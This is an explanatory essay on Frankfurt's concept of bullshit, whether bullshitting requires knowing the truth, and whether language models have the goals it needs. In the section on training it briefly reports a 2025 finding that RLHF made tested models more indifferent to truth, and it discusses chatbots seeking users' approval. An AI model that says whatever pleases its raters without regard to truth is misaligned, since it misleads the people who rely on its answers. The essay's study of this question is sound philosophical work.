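# Does bullshitting require knowing the truth, and can language models have the goals it requires?

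## What is bullshitting, and what is the dispute about language models?

Bullshitting, in the philosophical sense, is speaking without caring whether what one says is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its standard form in *On Bullshit*, an essay that first appeared in a journal in 1986 and became a surprise best-seller as a small book in 2005. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, writers have argued over whether the idea also fits language models, the neural networks that generate a chatbot's replies.

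Frankfurt gives the example of a Fourth of July speaker who talks grandly about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders received. Suppose three people give this speech, word for word. The first is a devout historian who believes every line and hopes the crowd will too, so she is speaking honestly. The second is lying, because he thinks the founders had no help from God but wants the town to believe they did. The third is Frankfurt's speaker, who is bullshitting. He may or may not believe what he says, and he doesn't care what anyone concludes about the founders. He wants the crowd to think of *him* as a patriot with deep feelings about his country's origins.

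All three speakers use the same words, so the difference must lie in their states of mind. The historian says only what she believes is true, and the liar wants the town to accept a claim he believes is false, so both must have a view about the facts. "Producing bullshit requires no such conviction," Frankfurt writes. The orator would still be bullshitting even if everything he said turned out to be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still at fault because of how it was made.

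A smaller example in Frankfurt's essay shows how little scheming bullshitting can involve. Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied, in disgust, that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein was objecting that Pascal wasn't trying to describe her feeling accurately, not that she had described it wrongly. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly harsh, as most people will, but the case isolates the indifference to truth that he takes to be the essence of bullshit.

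### Frankfurt's four conditions

Andreas Stokke, a philosopher at Uppsala University, has boiled the account down to four conditions:

- The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true or false.
- She does not care what her audience believes.
- She means to hide from the audience that she is bullshitting.
- Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same breath.

The orator cares a great deal what the crowd believes about him, so indifference to the audience's beliefs should be read as indifference to their beliefs about his topic, here the founders and God. He also fits the concealment requirement, because the speech would fail if his listeners saw that any patriotic sentence would have served him equally well.

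Critics have produced counterexamples to all four conditions, and Frankfurt himself gave up the ban on overlap with lying. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in Stokke and Fallis's *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025), he wrote that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, but may also happen to know unwelcome facts about the product. When they write the opposite, they bullshit and lie at once. Stokke and Fallis likewise use a modified version of the orator example to show that a speaker can know a claim is false without caring whether it is. Their orator tells the crowd the story of George Washington chopping down the cherry tree. She has researched Washington's life and firmly believes the story is false, so she is lying. But she doesn't care whether anyone believes it as long as she looks patriotic, so she is also bullshitting.

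Stokke and Fallis somewhat tentatively propose a test for this indifference to the truth. A speaker fails to be guided by the truth if she would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether she believed it or disbelieved it. In their example, Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man bound for Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would still have said it to make the sale if she had believed it, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation. If the dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was real, so he is lying without bullshitting.

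Louise may not differ from Jerry here. Perhaps she too would have said it because it was true, and been pleased that the truth helped sell umbrellas. Stokke and Fallis raise this difficulty themselves, and in earlier work they counted cases like hers as lying without bullshitting. The test is still useful because it replaces a vague attitude with a question about what would change if the speaker's beliefs changed.

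Indifference to the truth also varies in scope. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, imagines an advertising executive, Edwina, who works on a commercial implying that a diet pill is safe and effective. She has never asked herself whether it is, though she may care very much what is true about baseball or her children's opinion of her. Reitsma calls this indifference "local". Most human bullshitting is probably like Edwina's, and "global" indifference, to the truth of anything, would be much rarer. Reitsma also argues that indifference is not essential to bullshitting at all, since Edwina's colleague Ed, who knows that nobody has properly tested the pill, seems to be bullshitting the public just as she is.

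### Knowledge, belief, information and goals

The dispute about language models turns on two words, "know" and "goal", which people use loosely.

On the usual philosophical view, knowledge requires a true belief that is not true merely by luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but does not know it. Something can contain information without having any beliefs, as a printed almanac does when it lists the correct time of sunrise for every day of the year. Lying does not require knowledge in the strict sense either. Frankfurt's liar has to *think* he knows the truth, and if he is mistaken, he can end up telling the truth by accident. So the claim that a bullshitter must "know" part of the truth could refer to knowledge, belief or only information. A language model that answers thousands of factual questions correctly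 clearly contains information, but whether it believes any of it is disputed.

The speechwriter who wrote the Fourth of July speech and the teleprompter that displays it both serve the orator's aim of looking patriotic. The speechwriter also has aims of her own, such as getting paid, and would change her conduct to protect them. The teleprompter has a function but, as far as anyone supposes, no aims.

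Philosophers disagree about what a function is. On Larry Wright's 1973 account, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, so the teleprompter's function is to show text because that is why somebody put it on the stage. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function more closely to the plans that designers make for its use. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on both accounts to work out what sort of thing a language model is. Neither account implies that a thing with a function wants anything, so a system built to please its users is not necessarily trying to please them. But something that serves other people's goals can also have goals of its own, as the speechwriter does.

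### How a language model is trained

To train a language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The algorithm does this by reducing −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. This quantity is large when *p* is close to 0 and almost zero when *p* is close to 1. Repeating the process over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue nearly any text in a plausible way. The process never checks whether a sentence is true. If a document by a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the network scores well by predicting "flat".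 But most writers get most simple facts right, so a network that picks up those facts will usually predict better than one that doesn't.

A base model asked a question may answer it or may continue with five more questions, as if writing an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits those choices, commonly on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to B's. The language model then produces many answers, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring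 kinds of answer more likely, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers now often add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as working code. Human raters, however, may prefer a confident error to an awkward truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF was associated with greater indifference to truth in the models it tested. This finding describes the models' behaviour and does not establish whether they are pursuing any goal.

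### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the case against calling language models bullshitters can be stated in full. Different writers supply different parts of it.

1. Bullshitting is audience management, which means choosing words for the impression or reaction they produce in a listener.
2. Audience management depends on at least partial knowledge of the truth. (Call this the knowledge requirement.)
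3. Audience management also depends on having goals of one's own. (Call this the goal requirement.)
4. Language models have no goals of their own.
5. So language models do not bullshit.

Step 1 takes the orator as the model for every case. The philosopher Florian Cova's definition, which Wyatt sets out in *Output first*, supports this step. For Cova, a bullshitter cares more about the general impression he makes than about getting anyone to accept particular claims, and he is aware that he has no good reason to think that impression warranted. This requires more than indifference to truth, so someone who chattered on with no regard for truth but no wish to influence anybody would not be bullshitting. Pascal is a borderline case. Frankfurt supposes that she was probably trying to sound colourful or good-humoured, which is a very mild way of managing an audience. But Wittgenstein, as Frankfurt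 portrays him, is disgusted by her carelessness about the facts, and she would have been just as careless if she had not been trying to make any impression. Anyone who thinks this carelessness is enough for bullshitting should reject step 1, and will then have no reason to accept the conclusion.

Reitsma's reason for step 2 is that Edwina may ignore the science of the pill, but her commercial will flop if she ignores what television viewers are ready to believe. Frankfurt himself allows that the bullshitter looks at the facts when they help him get away with what he says. The truths Edwina needs are about her audience, and it is less clear whether she also needs any about her topic.

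Step 3 looks close to true by definition, because choosing words for their effect already involves aiming at something. What it rules out depends on what "goals of one's own" means. If a stable tendency to steer towards some result is enough, even a chess program meets the requirement. If a goal has to involve desire or conscious intention, very few machines could qualify, and perhaps none.

Much therefore depends on step 4. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a researcher's post on a Springer Nature site, asserts this step. It argues that Frankfurt's theory is about what a speaker *should* care about when speaking, and that such norms don't apply to a language model because it lacks "beliefs or goals". The post responds to the 2024 claim that ChatGPT is bullshit, which relies on a less demanding notion of indifference that something without goals could satisfy.

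The conclusion, step 5, follows from steps 1, 3 and 4 without step 2. If bullshitting is audience management, audience management requires goals, and language models have no goals, then language models don't bullshit, whatever a bullshitter has to know. Step 2, the knowledge requirement, is a claim about bullshitters in general, and accepting or rejecting it doesn't affect step 4.

Someone could accept step 2 and deny step 4, holding that bullshitters must know some of the truth and that a chatbot trained on human ratings really does pursue its users' approval. On this view, language models may well be bullshitters in the full sense, provided they have the knowledge that this pursuit demands. Someone else could deny step 2 and accept step 4, citing the car salesman in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* who assures a customer that the brake linings are brand new with no idea whether they are. On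 this second view, the salesman is bullshitting despite his ignorance because he wants the sale, but a language model is not bullshitting, since it wants nothing.

The KMWorld column itself reaches step 5 by a different argument, which doesn't involve goals. Its salesman can tell the difference between speaking the truth and making things up, even if he doesn't bother to. The column argues that a language model can't, and that nobody can disregard the truth without being able to regard it. This argument does depend on a knowledge requirement, and also on the premise that language models have no access to the truth. Testing that premise takes quite different evidence from settling whether models have goals. A model might turn out to track the truth of its own statements very well and still have no goals, in which case the column's argument would fail but the five-step argument would still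 hold.

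## How much of the truth must a bullshitter know?

Frankfurt says that bullshitting, unlike lying, requires no conviction about the truth. This seems to conflict with his remark a few lines later that the bullshitter's eye is not on the facts at all, except for facts "pertinent to his interest in getting away with what he says". That exception could be very large. A bullshitter who hopes to impress a room full of doctors needs to know some anatomy, because he won't get away with telling them that the liver pumps blood around the body.

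Frankfurt's examples from working life widen the exception further. He finds the clearest cases of bullshit in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word and image right. An opinion poll is a way to find out what is true. A candidate may not care whether his speeches are accurate, but he still wants accurate results from his pollster.

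The remarks are consistent if the bullshitter values facts only as tools. Frankfurt says that for most people, the falsity of a statement is in itself some reason not to make it, though often a weak one, while for the bullshitter it is in itself no reason either way. The words "in itself" allow falsity to matter for other reasons, such as the risk that a listener will notice. In the same way, a burglar wants accurate information about an alarm only to get past it. We can call this the instrumental use of truth, which means consulting the facts only because they help one get away with what one says.

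People can care about truth only as a means to something else without bullshitting. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, describes a student who gives correct answers in an exam but cares more about his grade than about the truth. He also imagines a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize above all, and who checks his evidence scrupulously because a false theory won't win one. It would be strange to call either of them a bullshitter. They seem to differ from bullshitters in how much truth their plans require. The scientist's plan works only if his theory is true, so he has a reason to care whether every part of it is true. The Fourth of July orator only has to avoid mistakes that the crowd would notice, and a patriotic falsehood they don't notice serves him as well as a fact. Cova himself concludes that bullshit shouldn't be defined by the speaker's attitude, since a pompous menu name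 for fish and potatoes can be bullshit even if its writer took care to make it accurate.

None of the writers discussed here states the knowledge requirement as a claim about all bullshitters. A defender would have to piece it together from Frankfurt's exception for useful facts, Reitsma's point that an advertiser can't ignore what viewers are ready to believe, and the philosopher Thomas Carson's examples of bullshitters who take great care over the truth. The psychologists Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang come closest to stating it directly in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (2020). Following the linguist Jörg Meibauer, they write that a bullshitter may not know whether everything he says is true, yet "is often aware of his unawareness". That makes such awareness common rather than necessary, and knowing this about himself may not help the bullshitter with his topic.

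### Four kinds of knowledge

"Partial knowledge of the truth" could mean knowledge of quite different things. Take a man who is selling a used boat:

- He may know the subject, such as whether the hull is sound.
- He may know what the buyer already believes, perhaps that wooden boats last for ever.
- He may know what the buyer can check. She can look under the deck, but she can't find out who sailed the boat forty years ago.
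- He may know the limits of his own knowledge, for instance that he has no idea whether the engine runs.

Fania Pascal told Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Frankfurt grants that she understood the phrase and knew that such a dog feels bad, but she didn't know anything more about how it feels, or even think she did. If she was hoping for sympathy, she misjudged Wittgenstein, although she knew him well. Nobody could check her comparison against a real dog's experience, but nothing suggests that she chose it for that reason. She doesn't seem to have thought about the limits of her knowledge either, since on Frankfurt's reading the mindlessness of the remark disgusts Wittgenstein. So if Pascal was bullshitting, bullshitting requires almost no knowledge, since she needed only to understand English and realise that run-over dogs are unhappy.

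A bullshitter may not even need to understand their own words. Cova repeats an anecdote about the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who ended a 1973 television interview with two baffling sentences full of repeated sounds. When a colleague later asked what he had meant, Lacan reportedly said he had chosen them for the assonance. If the story is true, he cared how the sentences sounded and not what they meant, which for Cova makes them a perfect instance of bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

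*Bullshit, trust, and evidence* (Briciu, 2021) discusses Stokke's example of a speaker who makes no calculation about her audience. Lisa and her friends are planning a fishing trip to a lake. One of them hopes the fishing will be good, and Lisa, caught up in the excitement, exclaims that it is outstanding, though she has no idea what it is like. Stokke and Briciu both expect many people to say that Lisa is bullshitting, even though she may not have noticed that she was guessing.

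Frankfurt treats ignorance as one of the main causes of bullshit. He thinks people can't avoid bullshitting when they have to speak about things they don't understand, as politicians constantly do, and as citizens do when they feel they should have an opinion on everything. He also describes someone who no longer believes that anybody can tell true statements from false ones. If such a person keeps making statements about the world, Frankfurt says, they can only be bullshit. Given these claims, it would be very odd to require that a bullshitter know his subject.

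The unprepared exam student is a slightly harder case. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, describes a student who hasn't studied and fills page after page with whatever she can recall from class, including misremembered technical terms. She needs some contact with the subject, because someone who had never attended a class wouldn't have the terms to misuse. But she mostly needs the vocabulary and a sense of what an exam answer looks like and what examiners tend to reward. Knowledge improves her chance of passing, but she would still be bullshitting if every term were wrong and she failed.

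### Carson's careful bullshitters

Carson's own exam student, whom Kotzee also discusses, is far more scrupulous. He can't answer the exam question, so he writes a careful essay on related topics and hopes the examiner will take it for an answer. He makes sure that what he writes is true. To do this, he has to know something about the subject and where his knowledge of it stops, or he might make a claim he can't support.

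Another of Carson's characters, a politician, knows everything relevant. Someone asks her whether she would nominate US Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. She opposes abortion and knows that her honest answer would drive away voters who support abortion rights, but she doesn't want anyone to catch her saying something false on television. So she says that many factors matter, praises the Court as a venerable institution and promises to choose someone with an outstanding legal mind.

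Carson also imagines himself teaching at a university that is intolerant of atheists. An administrator asks him whether a friend and colleague is an atheist. Carson knows that he is, but fears being caught if he flatly denies it. He replies instead that as a boy his friend always went to church and loved singing Christmas carols. He knows that this is false too, but he isn't worried that anyone will find out. He relies on knowing what the administrator can check to choose the falsehood that is less likely to be discovered.

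Briciu, like Meibauer, denies that this last case is bullshit. He considers it a lie combined with a misleading, irrelevant answer. The objection has some force, because an evasive speaker may care a great deal about the facts but want to keep them to himself. But evasive answers at least resemble other bullshit, and some philosophers think a speaker can bullshit by implication. The philosopher Jonathan Webber holds that this is possible even when everything the speaker says is strictly true. Kotzee takes from him the example of a BBC interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the British politician Michael Howard twelve times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard gave replies that Kotzee describes as correct but evasive, for example that he had been entitled to express his views.

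Bullshitting by implication can take very little knowledge. In an example of Briciu's, Ann asks Bea whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea doesn't know or care, but she wants to look well informed. She knows that Smith often travels to New York, so she mentions his trips and lets Ann infer that he has a girlfriend. Bea picked her statement because it was true and safe to say, but she doesn't care whether the answer it implies is true.

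Carson's cases are good evidence that a bullshitter can know his subject thoroughly and still take care to say only what is true. They don't show that every bullshitter has to be so well informed, and Lisa and the unprepared student are bullshitters who aren't.

### Getting away with five claims

Knowledge does change a bullshitter's chance of success, and a small calculation shows which kinds matter most. Suppose a cathedral guide wants tourists to think he is learned, and makes five claims about the building. The tourists carry a guidebook that covers four in ten of the things a guide might say, and they look up everything it covers. If he chooses his claims without regard to what the guidebook covers, they have a 0.4 chance of checking each one, assuming that this chance is the same for true and false claims and independent from one claim to the next. The tourists catch him only if they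 check a false claim.

Suppose the guide is guessing and is right half the time. The chance that a given claim is false and gets checked is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so his chance of making all five claims without being caught is 0.8⁵, about 33%. If he has studied the cathedral and is right nine times in ten, the risk per claim falls to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and his chance of not being caught rises to 0.96⁵, about 82%. In general, a speaker who makes *n* claims with accuracy *a* to an audience that checks each with probability *c* avoids being caught with probability (1 − *c*(1 − *a*))ⁿ.

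Now suppose that he has read the guidebook's table of contents and nothing else. He sees that it covers dates, architects and measurements but has no chapter on the masons' private lives. So he talks only about the masons, their quarrels and the songs they sang. The tourists can't catch him, and he succeeds every time without knowing anything about the cathedral. The gap between the strategies widens as he keeps talking:

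| How the guide chooses his claims | Gets away with five claims | Gets away with twenty claims |
|---|---|---|
| He guesses and is right half the time | 33% | 1% |
| He has studied and is right nine times in ten | 82% | 44% |
| He tells only stories that the guidebook doesn't cover | 100% | 100% |

Knowing which of his claims are guesses can help him just as much. Suppose he is rightly certain of half his material and guesses at the rest, and half his guesses are right, so 75% of his material is true. If he can't tell which half is which, he gets away with five claims with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%. If he can, and uses only the half he is certain of, he is never wrong. He doesn't need to learn any new facts about the cathedral to do this, but he does end up telling his tourists only the truth.

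The tourists' existing beliefs also matter, because they can reject a story without looking it up. If each tale about the masons has a one in twenty chance of sounding absurd, the guide has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of telling five without any sounding absurd. People may also accept a falsehood that anyone could check, because it is widely believed. Kotzee imagines trying to impress his hosts at an art gallery by comparing an installation to the Eskimos and their hundred words for snow. He knows the claim about snow is false, but people repeat it so often that he can expect his hosts to accept it.

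The guide's perfect record depends on his freedom to choose the topic. If a tourist asks him who built the tower, he has to answer, admit ignorance or visibly change the subject. Frankfurt quotes lines by Ezra Pound in which a speaker challenges someone who has apparently claimed to know the Bible to name its books: "Name 'em, don't bullshit ME." That demand takes away the other man's choice of topic. Examiners do the same to every student, and they can check far more than a tourist can. Against an audience that checks nine claims in ten, the guesser gets away with five claims about 5% of the time, while someone who is right nine times in ten does so about 62% of the time. So a bullshitter needs to know the subject when his listeners know it well and choose the questions.

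Frankfurt gives a reason to think that bullshitters usually have more freedom than this. In a novel by Eric Ambler, a father teaches his son that you should never tell a lie when you can "bullshit your way through". Frankfurt explains that a liar has to insert one falsehood at a particular point and make it fit the truths around it. A bullshitter can fake the surroundings too, and can take the conversation wherever is easiest. People also tend to forgive bullshit more readily than lies, so a single failed claim may do the speaker little harm. In the calculation, one failure ends the game, so it overstates how much accuracy a bullshitter needs.

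Even the successful guide may not need to know what the guidebook covers. Another guide, who has never seen the book, might start with a hundred stories and drop each one that a tourist challenges. After a few seasons he has a safe repertoire, mostly about masons, and no idea why those stories survived. His habits contain information about what tourists can check, but he may have no beliefs about it. To succeed reliably, a speaker does need something that connects what he says to the facts about his audience, and there are theorems about how much of the world a successful agent must represent. But the guide's case suggests that this connection needn't be knowledge in the ordinary sense.

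### How much truth can guide a speaker before it stops being bullshit?

If a bullshitter can use the facts, there might be a point at which he uses them so much that he is no longer bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis have given two accounts of indifference to truth that place this point differently.

Their 2017 account concerns indifference to inquiry, the shared project of finding out how things are. A conversation always has some question under discussion, such as when the bus leaves. Someone bullshits about that question if she answers it without caring whether her evidence suggests the answer is true or false. The definition mentions her evidence but doesn't require her to have any, so a speaker who knows nothing about buses can easily meet it.

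Louise, the umbrella seller, isn't bullshitting on this account, because she wants her customer to accept a particular answer about the weather in Chicago, one she believes is false. Stokke and Fallis contrast her with children who send a stranger the wrong way for fun and want the answer to be false for its own sake. Jerry, who invents a dinner, isn't bullshitting either, because he also wants the friend who invited him to accept a particular answer. But the orator who tells the cherry tree story is bullshitting, because she has no interest in settling any question about George Washington and would say anything that made her look patriotic. Carson's politician is bullshitting too, even if everything she says is true, because she isn't trying to answer the question about the Supreme Court. The 2017 account therefore doesn't limit how much a bullshitter may know about the subject or how careful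 she may be to say only true things.

The account also seems to include too much. Cova imagines Bob, who has a medical condition and has grown so tired of questions about his health that he always says "fine" without thinking. Bob meets the definition, but it seems wrong to accuse him of bullshitting. Briciu complains that the account also leaves out people who sincerely spread pseudoscience, such as a parent who reads on the internet that vaccines cause autism and wants to warn others. Briciu thinks such talk is bullshit because the speaker is careless about evidence. On his view, a bullshitter can be completely mistaken about the limits of her own knowledge, and that mistake may be part of what is wrong with her.

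Under the 2025 test, which no longer mentions inquiry, a speaker is bullshitting if she would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether or not she believed it. By this test Louise is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis support the contrast by noting that one could complain to Louise, "You're just saying that it's always raining to sell the umbrella!" A similar complaint to Jerry would be unfair if his dinner were real. They add in a note that Jerry arguably would be bullshitting if his overriding aim were to avoid dinner at his friend's house. The verdict therefore depends on his motives, since he knows the same things in both versions of the story.

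The test concerns what the speaker *would* do if she had a belief about what she is saying, so she doesn't need to have one. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can count as a bullshitter, and so can an expert who would say the same thing whatever she had learned. The test excludes a speaker whose choice of words responds to the facts. Carson's careful exam student would cross out any sentence he came to believe was false, so he is guided by the truth and the 2025 test, as it stands, can't count him as a bullshitter. Carson does count him as one, and Stokke and Fallis's earlier account could too.

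The same reasoning applies to the cathedral guide, with a consequence that Stokke and Fallis don't draw. Suppose he has studied the building and leaves out every date he thinks is wrong, in case the tourists look it up. When he gives a date, he is guided by the truth about dates, even if he cares only about looking learned. When he moves on to the masons, he would tell the same stories whatever he believed about them, so he is bullshitting again. By the 2025 test, using knowledge of the subject to survive a check makes a speaker less of a bullshitter about that claim. Using knowledge of the audience doesn't have this effect. A candidate who learns from a poll which stories voters like can keep improving his bullshit indefinitely, because the poll gives him no reason to stop telling a story he believes is false.

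This suggests a weaker knowledge requirement. To bullshit well and repeatedly, a speaker usually has to choose words that reflect some truths about the audience, especially what it believes and can check. Knowing the subject helps mainly when the audience can test the speaker on it. Bullshitting badly, or only once, may need no more than Pascal had.

### Experiments on people

In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), the American psychologist John Petrocelli reported two experiments on what prompts people to bullshit. According to Discover's *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, the first examined the effects of how much people knew about a topic, how socially obliged they felt to give an opinion, and how much their audience knew. Littrell and colleagues add that participants wrote about a topic after learning whether an expert or a non-expert would evaluate their answers. Petrocelli found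 that people bullshit when they feel obliged to talk about things they know little about, and when they expect others to let it pass. They did it less when the audience seemed hard to satisfy.

The result about obligation fits Frankfurt's view that ignorance of the subject encourages bullshit. Jarrett (2018) gives the example of a gym instructor who, in the week after a royal wedding, announced that no other country comes close to Britain on big occasions. The instructor was probably under some pressure to have an opinion and had probably never compared countries. *Bullshitting and bullibility* (2024) says that one use of bullshit is to explain things in areas where people are obliged to give opinions about more than they know.

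Petrocelli's result about audiences concerns what bullshitters know about their listeners' ability to check them. His participants adjusted their behaviour to the chance of getting away with it, much as the guide does when he reads the table of contents. A sentence about who would read their answers was enough for them to do this. The experiments measured how much people bullshit. Participants tended to do it less in front of experts, but that doesn't show that anyone used facts about the topic to do it better.

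In *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, Turpin and colleagues (2020) measured skill at bullshitting by assessing how well people could produce satisfying and seemingly accurate explanations of concepts that don't exist. Their two studies had 1,017 participants in total, all undergraduates who took part for course credit, according to The Oikofuge's *More About Bullshit*. Better bullshitters tended to be more intelligent. Observers also judged them to be more intelligent, according to the published paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2021) reprinted under the paper's title.

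A made-up concept has no truth for anyone to know, so these people can't have succeeded by knowing the subject. This is the most direct experimental evidence that bullshitting doesn't require such knowledge. It doesn't show that they succeeded without knowing anything. To explain a fake economics term convincingly, it surely helps to have general knowledge of how real economists write, and a sense of what readers would expect the term to mean and find plausible. Turpin and colleagues suggest that bullshitting is an energetically efficient way to impress people, which makes sense if one can do it without first learning the subject.

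Littrell and colleagues asked how often people bullshit and what else is true of those who do it most. They described everyday situations that might tempt someone to bullshit, without using the word, and asked people how often they behaved that way. The answers fell into two groups. Persuasive bullshitting aims to impress, often by exaggerating one's knowledge or skill. Evasive bullshitting avoids a direct answer that might hurt or embarrass someone, as Carson's politician does. One item, "Regardless of whether I actually know what I'm talking about", would have measured ignorance of the subject directly, but the researchers dropped it because the answers were too lopsided.

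For their first study, they recruited 361 people online from the United States and Canada. Participants also filled in an overclaiming questionnaire, in which they said how familiar they were with a list of things, some of which don't exist. People who reported more persuasive bullshitting claimed more knowledge of the nonexistent things. The correlation was 0.24 after the researchers allowed for evasive bullshitting, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the overall overclaiming score it was 0.20, so the two measures shared only about 4% of their variation. Evasive bullshitting had no significant relation to overclaiming once the researchers allowed for persuasive bullshitting.

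A second study, with 317 participants, compared bullshitting with lying. People who bullshitted more also lied more (a correlation of 0.65), but a statistical analysis of the questions separated the two behaviors. Acceptance of lying also correlated more strongly with how often people lied (0.54) than with how often they bullshitted (0.40). This separation matters for the knowledge requirement because, if everyday bullshitting were just a kind of lying, bullshitters would need beliefs about the truth for the same reason liars do.

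In a third study, 300 people took overclaiming tests about politics. One test contained ten propositions, three of them fake, and anyone who agreed or disagreed with a proposition was given a text box to explain why. Persuasive bullshitting correlated with overclaiming at 0.15 on this test and at 0.18 on an ordinary list of political terms. Participants also read four social situations and rated how likely they would be to tell the truth, lie or evade. Evasive bullshitting correlated only weakly with their likelihood of evading, at 0.12, and much more strongly with their likelihood of lying, at 0.39, so the evasive scale may also be measuring a good deal of plain dishonesty.

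Overclaiming is ambiguous evidence about whether people know the limits of their own knowledge. Someone who says he could talk intelligently about a concept that doesn't exist may have fooled himself, or he may know that he has never heard of it and want to look clever. Littrell and colleagues think that frequent bullshitters may be bullshitting themselves as well as others. In their next paper, people who often bullshit to persuade were also more easily fooled by pseudo-profound sentences and fake news headlines, as PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* (2021) reports. This supports the self-deception reading, because people who fall for a fake headline are not pretending to know something. The researchers found no such weakness in evasive bullshitters, who tend to be more analytical according to PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit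 some bullshitters* (2021). One would expect this if dodging a question takes some awareness of what one doesn't know or doesn't want to reveal.

In Littrell and colleagues' three studies, people who reported more persuasive bullshitting, the kind meant to impress others, scored lower on short tests of numeracy and vocabulary, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.31. Turpin and colleagues found that skilled bullshitters were more intelligent. The findings are compatible because the first concerns how often people bullshit and the second how well they do it. The people who bullshit most to impress others seem, on average, to have less of the ability that would help them do it well.

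## Does pursuing a goal require an accurate picture of the world?

The knowledge requirement is a special case of the idea that anything which reliably reaches its goals must represent how things are. If this idea is right, a speaker who reliably impresses people must represent something correctly, but not necessarily his topic.

### The road to Larissa and the burglar

In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the town of Larissa but has the right opinion about which road leads there. He will guide other travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why, then, anybody prizes knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless they were tied down. People likewise lose their true opinions unless they work out why they are true,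 which turns the opinions into knowledge.

Socrates applies this to politicians, saying that Themistocles and other leaders of Athens guided the city by correct opinion rather than knowledge, which is why they couldn't teach anyone else to do the same. He likens them to soothsayers, who say many true things while "knowing nought of what they say". Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator could be like this. A correct hunch that the crowd likes to hear about the founders would serve him as well as a survey, for as long as he keeps it.

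The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does, because knowledge is less easily lost. *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins, 2021) quotes and defends his main example, in which a burglar spends all night ransacking a house despite the risk of discovery. Williamson thinks the best explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Suppose he had only believed it, because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would have been true, but he would probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and left. Knowledge does not depend on a false premise in this way, so he would be less likely to lose it as he searched.

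In *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, Magnus and Cohen (2003) reply to a similar example, in which a visitor knocks on your door and you stay quiet. He is likely to take offence only if he keeps believing that you are in, and Williamson holds that he is more likely to keep believing this if he knew it to begin with. Magnus and Cohen answer that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his reaction equally well. They add that people can forget what they know, so even knowledge doesn't guarantee that a belief will last. Logins suspects that if a substitute explains behaviour as well as knowledge does, it implicitly refers to knowledge.

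Both sides of this dispute accept that a true belief is more useful if it can survive a setback, and that point matters more for bullshitting than the dispute itself. Suppose an orator misreads a poll and concludes that the crowd loves George Washington. He may drop the subject at the first heckle, even if the crowd does love Washington. To persevere, he would need a better-grounded belief about the crowd, but he wouldn't need to find out whether Washington chopped down a cherry tree.

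### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, tried to turn the general idea into a theorem. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. The outside temperature *S* varies at random, the thermostat responds with an action *R*, and together they determine the room temperature *Z*. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when *Z* is as predictable as possible, which they define as having the lowest possible entropy. Entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes.

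They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Suppose that on cold days a thermostat picks at random between two settings, which lead to different room temperatures. One of those temperatures must be at least as common overall as the other. If the thermostat always picked the setting that leads to that temperature, the outcomes would be more lopsided and their entropy lower, so the original thermostat can't have been among the most successful. A thermostat that picks at random between settings that lead to the same temperature could be among the most successful, but it would be more complicated than necessary.

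Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one response to each state, a model of the system. They admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". A more serious problem is that the rule may assign the *same* response to every state. Suppose an orator has one speech that every crowd applauds. If he always gives that speech, he regulates applause perfectly, and by Conant and Ashby's standard his habit is a model of his audiences, even if he cannot tell them apart.

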